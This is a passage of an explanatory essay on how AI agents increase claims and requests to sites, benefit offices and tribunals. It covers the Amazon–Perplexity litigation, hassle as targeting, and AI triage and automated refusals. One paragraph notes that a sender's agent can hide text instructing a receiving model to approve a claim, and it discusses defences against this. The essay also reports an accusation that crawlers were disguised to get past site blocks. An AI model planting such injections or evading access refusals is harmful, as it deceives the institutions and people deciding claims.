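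Payment networks have made the most progress in linking agents to the people they act for. In 2025 Mastercard and Visa introduced payment credentials for agents that a cardholder authorizes, so a shop can see that someone authorized the purchase. There is no widely accepted equivalent for complaints, bug reports or web pages. An agent ID doesn't make users accountable if they have few assets or live somewhere the receiver can't pursue them, and the receiver may blame the wrong person if an attacker has taken over the agent. Attaching a name to every request an agent makes would create a detailed record of its user's life, unless the ID uses pseudonyms.

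### Whether a site may refuse a user's own agent

All of these schemes assume that a site may turn away agents that don't comply. Website owners have long used robots.txt, a file Martijn Koster proposed in 1994, to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the formal standard, adopted in 2022, states that the rules don't control access.

Robots.txt was written for crawlers, and it is less clear whether it applies to a program that fetches one page because a person asked for it. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tells site owners that its user-requested fetches generally ignore the file. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of also disguising crawlers as an ordinary browser to reach sites that had blocked them. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had misattributed the traffic.

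The same company is the defendant in the main American court case. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it didn't authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

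In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. It reasoned that customers' permission didn't matter without Amazon's, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026).

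On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw the order out. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that Perplexity's customers, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10 the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

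The ruling doesn't cover other kinds of legal claim, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also depends on the Comet browser running on the customer's own machine, so it may not protect the many agents that run entirely on their developers' servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises companies that build agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit.

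Amazon has since shifted to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true and concerns who connects to Amazon, it could undermine the ground on which Perplexity won. The previous evening, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove its store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

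Amazon argues that a service that buys on customers' behalf should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps must do with restaurants. It also alleges that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, captures login details and scrapes account data. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the conflict as part of a larger one over who controls the relationship with the customer when an agent does the buying.

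Perplexity's supporters include Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). A browser also acts for its user in ways that websites may dislike, such as blocking ads, so a broad right to refuse a user's software could reach well beyond AI. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that server owners need to be able to fend off hostile traffic but will claim more control than they need. If they enforce that control through contracts, people could face legal trouble for visits they didn't know a site had forbidden.

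Amazon's public complaints about Muse don't include congestion, and blocking all agents would be a clumsy way to control it. A shopping agent uses its owner's account, so Amazon already knows which customer to count. It could give each account the same token bucket whether a person or a program is browsing. An agent that opened 50 pages a minute would use up its tokens, while a customer reading reviews would never notice the limit. A news site or library catalog that lets people read without logging in can't do this, so it has to guess who is a bot, ask every reader for a credential, or serve the traffic.

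## Adding capacity, and whether the extra load is waste

Fees, caps and identity checks all block some actions. This avoids wasted work if those actions were worth little, but it does harm if they came from people with valid claims who could not make them before. A receiver therefore needs some idea of what the extra actions are worth before deciding whether to limit the load or handle it.

### Unmet need and contests

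Suppose a benefit pays $500 and 100 people qualify, but 40 of them don't claim it because the form is too hard. With agents filling in the form, 30 of those 40 now claim. If each claim takes $30 of staff time, the office spends $900 more on processing and pays out $15,000 more. Taxpayers provide the $15,000, so it isn't new wealth, but it reaches people the law was meant to help. These 30 claims are *unmet need*, meaning valid claims that people hadn't filed because filing was hard.

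Suppose a council awards ten grants of $5,000 to community groups, and agents increase applications from 40 to 100. Each application costs $30 to read, so the extra 60 cost the council $1,800, and it still gives away $50,000. This is a *contest* over a fixed prize, like the earlier one for 20 jobs, and the new applications help only if some of them describe better projects.

When a budget is fixed, people with unmet needs can end up competing for the same money. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, according to Schmitz and colleagues. If the budget stays at $30,000 and 90 people claim the $500 benefit instead of 60, each gets about $333.

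The most useful evidence is the success rate of the additional actions, which is extra successes divided by extra actions. If claims rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and successful ones from 400 to 550, the new claims succeed 30% of the time and the old ones 40%. In a pure contest, the number of successes can't rise. An experiment could also give agents to half the applicants in some towns and to nobody in others. If applicants without an agent do worse in the towns where others have one than in the towns where nobody does, they are in a contest.

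Appeals over special education in England look like unmet need. Parents can ask their local council for a plan that sets out the support a child with special needs must receive, and can appeal to a tribunal if they disagree with its decision. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports that the tribunal received 4.3 times as many appeals in early 2026 as five years earlier, while the success rate has stayed close to 100% for more than a decade. The steady success rate suggests that the additional appeals are about as sound as the old ones, but the backlog has grown more than sixfold, so the tribunal hasn't yet decided many of the newest appeals.

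AI may have had little to do with this rise, since requests for support had been growing for a decade. But the example shows that a surge in claims can consist almost entirely of good ones. It also suggests that the cheapest place to add capacity may be the council rather than the tribunal, because a council that made better initial decisions would face fewer appeals.

### Hassle as a way to choose who gets help

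Economists have a serious argument for leaving some hassle in place. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) consider a government that wants to help people in need but can't observe who they are. It can require applicants to go through an *ordeal*, a burden that benefits nobody. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10. If applying reduces well-being by 11 units, the first person still applies, for a net gain of 89, while the second doesn't.

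An ordeal, such as a tedious form, may leave needy people better off. If 50 needy people and 50 others share $10,000, each gets $100. If the form keeps the others away, each needy person gets $200, and is better off as long as they would pay less than $100 to avoid filling it out.

For this to work, the ordeal has to burden the wrong applicants much more than the right ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested that requiring menial work might do this, because people with a hidden income have better uses for their time. They also defended, as a general rule, paying for some medical care only in hospital, since very sick patients usually want to be there anyway. They knew this rule could go wrong, because President Reagan had to waive it for a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, where her care would also have been much cheaper.

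The argument reverses if hassle is a greater burden for needy people. An appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model then gives the opposite result, for example when applying takes mental effort instead of time. Suppose a form is a burden of 120 units to a sick person who would gain 100, and 5 units to a healthy person who would gain 10. The healthy person applies, and the sick person, who would benefit more, does not.

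An agent that cuts all these burdens a hundredfold brings in everyone the form had kept out. The office gets more low-value claims where the form had deterred less needy people, and more of the claims the program exists for where it had deterred people who were sick or confused.

### Who drops out when applying gets harder

Deshpande and Li tested this by comparing areas before and after the US Social Security Administration closed a field office that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. In an area that used to have 1,000 applications and 500 approvals, that would mean 100 fewer applications and 80 fewer approvals. Unless the closings also made people who still applied less likely to be approved, the missing applications were 1.6 times as likely to succeed as the average one. The decline was largest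 among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. The closings seem to have deterred people more by crowding neighboring offices than by making the journey longer.

Work requirements, one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's own examples, have also done badly. *Screening Out the Needy* (2026) uses five states' records from SNAP, the American program that helps poor people buy food. Requiring adults without disabilities or dependents to work reduced participation by 7% and didn't increase employment. The people who dropped out disproportionately had low incomes, and the study finds that the social costs exceeded the savings.

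Los Angeles County approved 43.5% of SNAP applications in 2018–2019, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. It rejected 33.7% because the applicant missed an interview and only 6.5% because the applicant didn't qualify. Some of those who missed the interview may have known they would fail it. But in an experiment with 65,000 applicants, *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* found that letting people start the interview when it suited them raised approvals by six percentage points. If all the extra approvals went to people who would otherwise have missed their interview, about one in six applicants who missed an interview had a valid claim. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2025), in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, found that rejection on procedural grounds like these left households with more debt, more missed payments and lower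 credit scores.

Other experiments support Nichols and Zeckhauser. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) compared Indonesian villages where people had to apply for a cash benefit with villages where the government enrolled everyone who passed the same asset test. Beneficiaries were substantially poorer in the villages where people had to apply. Making the application slightly harder didn't improve targeting further, so even this experiment supports only a small hurdle.

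*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports the experiment closest to what an agent does. It followed 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those who received no outreach enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter about their eligibility and 18% of those also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letters and help were healthier and received smaller benefits than those who enrolled on their own. So the outreach attracted valid claims, but not from the neediest people, and most of those offered both the letter and help still didn't enroll.

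Kleinman (2024) describes the conflict as unresolved, and differences in the kind of hassle probably explain part of it. Language models mainly remove the work of understanding rules and filling in forms, which is hardest for people who are ill or have little education. They don't remove travel or waiting in line. Governments therefore probably lose little targeting when agents do the paperwork for benefits. This doesn't apply to job applications or bug reports, where effort used to be a useful signal.

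A hassle can be too expensive to administer even when it mainly deters people with less need. Unrath studied the quarterly reports that SNAP recipients had to file and concludes that abolishing them improved overall welfare, even if they mostly deterred higher earners, because processing them cost more than the better targeting saved.

### Simpler forms and payments without an application

If much of the extra load is unmet need, the receiver should try to handle more of it. One way is to ask for less information, using a form with fixed fields for a case number, a date and an amount, which leaves no room for a 160-page report. Software can then compare each answer with existing records, so that staff see only the claims that don't match.

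The weak point is that those mismatches can lead to automatic refusals. The INSS, Brazil's social security agency, decides many benefit claims automatically. Its auditors examined 261 automatic refusals, and the INSS reports that 110 of them (42%) resulted from answers on the form that conflicted with the claimant's own documents or the agency's records. A person might have noticed that the claimant had misunderstood the question. Software could also point out the conflict while the claimant is filling in the form, but only if it is designed to.

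Governments can avoid the queue by paying people without requiring them to apply. In 2021 the United States automatically sent an expanded child tax credit to families it could already identify as eligible, and child poverty fell to a record low while the payments lasted. But take-up was lower among the poorest families, many of whom don't file the tax returns that the government used to find them. Automatic enrollment in the Indonesian experiment had a different drawback, because it included better-off people who wouldn't have bothered to apply.

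Such a system is slow to build. Moynihan's *Can We Automate the Safety Net?* draws on interviews with people who had promoted or helped build automatic enrollment. They described decentralization as one of the main obstacles, because states and sometimes counties run many federally funded programs. One expert said that a change to automatic renewals of Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, would have to happen 50 times in California alone, with 50 software vendors to persuade. Automatic payment also works only for entitlements that follow from facts the government already holds, so it can't replace a lawsuit or an objection to a building.

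### AI that reads for the receiver

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarizes interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The other searches official guidance on conditions in the applicant's country and saved 37 minutes per case. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found no difference with either tool.

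These savings are probably overstated. Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, but the 23 minutes don't include the time spent checking. The trials were also small, and officials logged their own times. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, doubts that language models make this kind of work faster at all and argues that the need to verify AI output often increases the workload. The trials are some evidence against that, but a full test would include the specialists' hours.

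The gains were much larger in a public consultation, where officials don't have to decide each case. Consult, a tool built by the British government, suggests a list of themes from the responses, lets the policy team edit the list, and then assigns every response to the themes. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the 11 minutes per submission that Cambridge's planners needed, people would have taken over 9,000 hours to process the responses, though the planners' work went beyond sorting.

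The government reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of human experts 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. A third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them about 80% of the time, if the matches were independent. On the government's other measure, a better one that runs from 0 to 1, Consult's agreement with the two groups was 0.79 and 0.82, and the groups' agreement with each other was 0.74. So Consult sorted responses about as consistently as people do.

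But 22 hours of checking comes to under two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read most of them, though the team did read the responses from major organizations closely. That may be acceptable when the aim is to learn which themes came up, but it wouldn't be for 50,000 benefit claims.

### When one stage speeds up and the next can't

Having to wait discourages some requests, so faster processing can attract more, just as a wider road attracts more traffic. Appeals over British social security benefits now take 35 weeks on average. Someone who wouldn't wait that long over a small sum might appeal if a decision took five weeks.

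However, speed attracts only people who want an answer. Some people benefit from delay, such as a debtor who can put off paying or an asylum seeker with a weak case who can stay in the country until the case ends. A faster system is less useful to them. Britain has sharply sped up its first decisions on asylum, and claims haven't risen. The Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* (2026) reports that 101,000 people claimed asylum in 2025, compared with 105,000 in 2024. Euronews' *UK asylum applications drop by more than a fifth* (2026) reports a much larger fall since then. War, policing and policy elsewhere also affect these numbers, so they don't isolate the effect of faster decisions.

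The faster decisions shortened the queue. Euronews reports that 40,168 people were waiting for a first decision in June 2026, 56% fewer than a year earlier. But more decisions also meant more refusals, which led to more appeals. Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption (2026), in *The UK's asylum backlog*, count 63,000 new appeals in 2025 and only 26,000 decided, which left a record 80,000 waiting. AI summaries can't explain the progress on first decisions, because the Home Office hadn't yet put the summarizing tool into regular use, according to a minister's 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

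Appeals need judges, and a government can't hire judges as quickly as it can rent computers. It has to find experienced lawyers, train them, and provide courtrooms and interpreters. In *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026), the UK government promises that the tribunal that hears these appeals will have 19% more sitting days this year than in 2024–25. If decisions rose by 19% too, the tribunal would decide about 31,000 appeals a year, half the number it received in 2025.

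Earlier investment might have kept the backlogs from growing. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that this would have taken 35% more capacity since 2021–22 for immigration and asylum, 21% more for special education appeals, and only 13% more for social security appeals. Tribunals could gain some of that capacity without new judges by suspending fewer hearings on the day. The share they suspend has risen from about 10–15% in 2010 to 20–25%. Cutting it from 25% to 10% would raise the number of completed hearings by a fifth, about as much as the new sitting days. But judges often suspend a hearing because a document or a witness is missing, and some of those causes are outside the tribunal's control.

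### When software refuses a claim

A receiver that can't read everything will be tempted to let software reject some of it. Brazil's social security agency, the INSS, has done this on a large scale. It analyzed 2.2 million claims automatically in 2023, 70% more than the year before, according to Anota Manaus, a local news site. Correio da Manhã (2025) reports that the federal audit court later found faults in 13.2% of refusals made by staff and 10.9% of those made automatically.

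On these figures, the software was no worse than the people it replaced. But the refusals by staff date from 2023 and the automatic ones from early 2024, and the two groups may have handled different kinds of claim. Anota Manaus adds that another 28.6% of the cases had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrongful refusal. The CGU, Brazil's federal comptroller, linked automatic analysis to a higher rate of refusal. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that a newer audit still found the goal of shorter queues only partly met. The audits concern automation in general, not language models.

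The harm a filter does depends on whether the load is waste or unmet need. The table shows a filter that correctly judges 95% of valid claims and 95% of invalid ones, applied to two groups of 1,000 claims.

| | 100 valid claims, 900 invalid | 900 valid claims, 100 invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the filter rejects | 860 | 140 |
| Valid claims among them | 5 | 45 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 0.6% | 32% |
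| Claims left for staff | 140 | 860 |

When most claims are invalid, the filter saves staff 86% of their reading and wrongly rejects five people, but when most are valid, it saves 14% and wrongly rejects 45. A filter that works well for mostly invalid claims would therefore be a bad choice for England's special education appeals.

Senders also adapt to filters. A claimant's agent can rewrite a submission until a similar model accepts it, or hide text in a document that instructs the receiving model to approve. A filter's accuracy on last year's claims may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on next year's. The best defense is to check evidence the sender didn't write, such as an employer's payroll records or a doctor's own register. Running a reproducer serves much the same purpose at curl. Staff can also review a random sample of the filter's decisions, which would reveal new tricks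 sooner.

Another safeguard is to let software approve clear cases but never refuse one. The software then never rejects a valid claim, and staff decide the remaining cases. But automatic approval helps dishonest senders, as the fake medical certificates in Brazil showed. This design is safest for small payments that the agency can recover later.

The law often determines whether AI can decide a case alone. The European Union's data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, though national laws can authorize exceptions. The Home Office designed its tools so that they can't decide a case. Critics doubt that this protects applicants enough. EIN, a British immigration law site, describes a legal opinion which warns that the tools may filter out crucial information. The opinion also warns that asylum seekers don't see the output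 or even learn that officials will use AI, which would leave them unable to correct errors in a summary.

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that tired officials miss things too, and that a wrongly refused applicant can appeal to a person. But appeals take judges' time, and the tribunal was already the slowest part of the system. If a filter wrongly refuses 45 people and half of them appeal, the tribunal has 22 or 23 more cases, most of them well founded.
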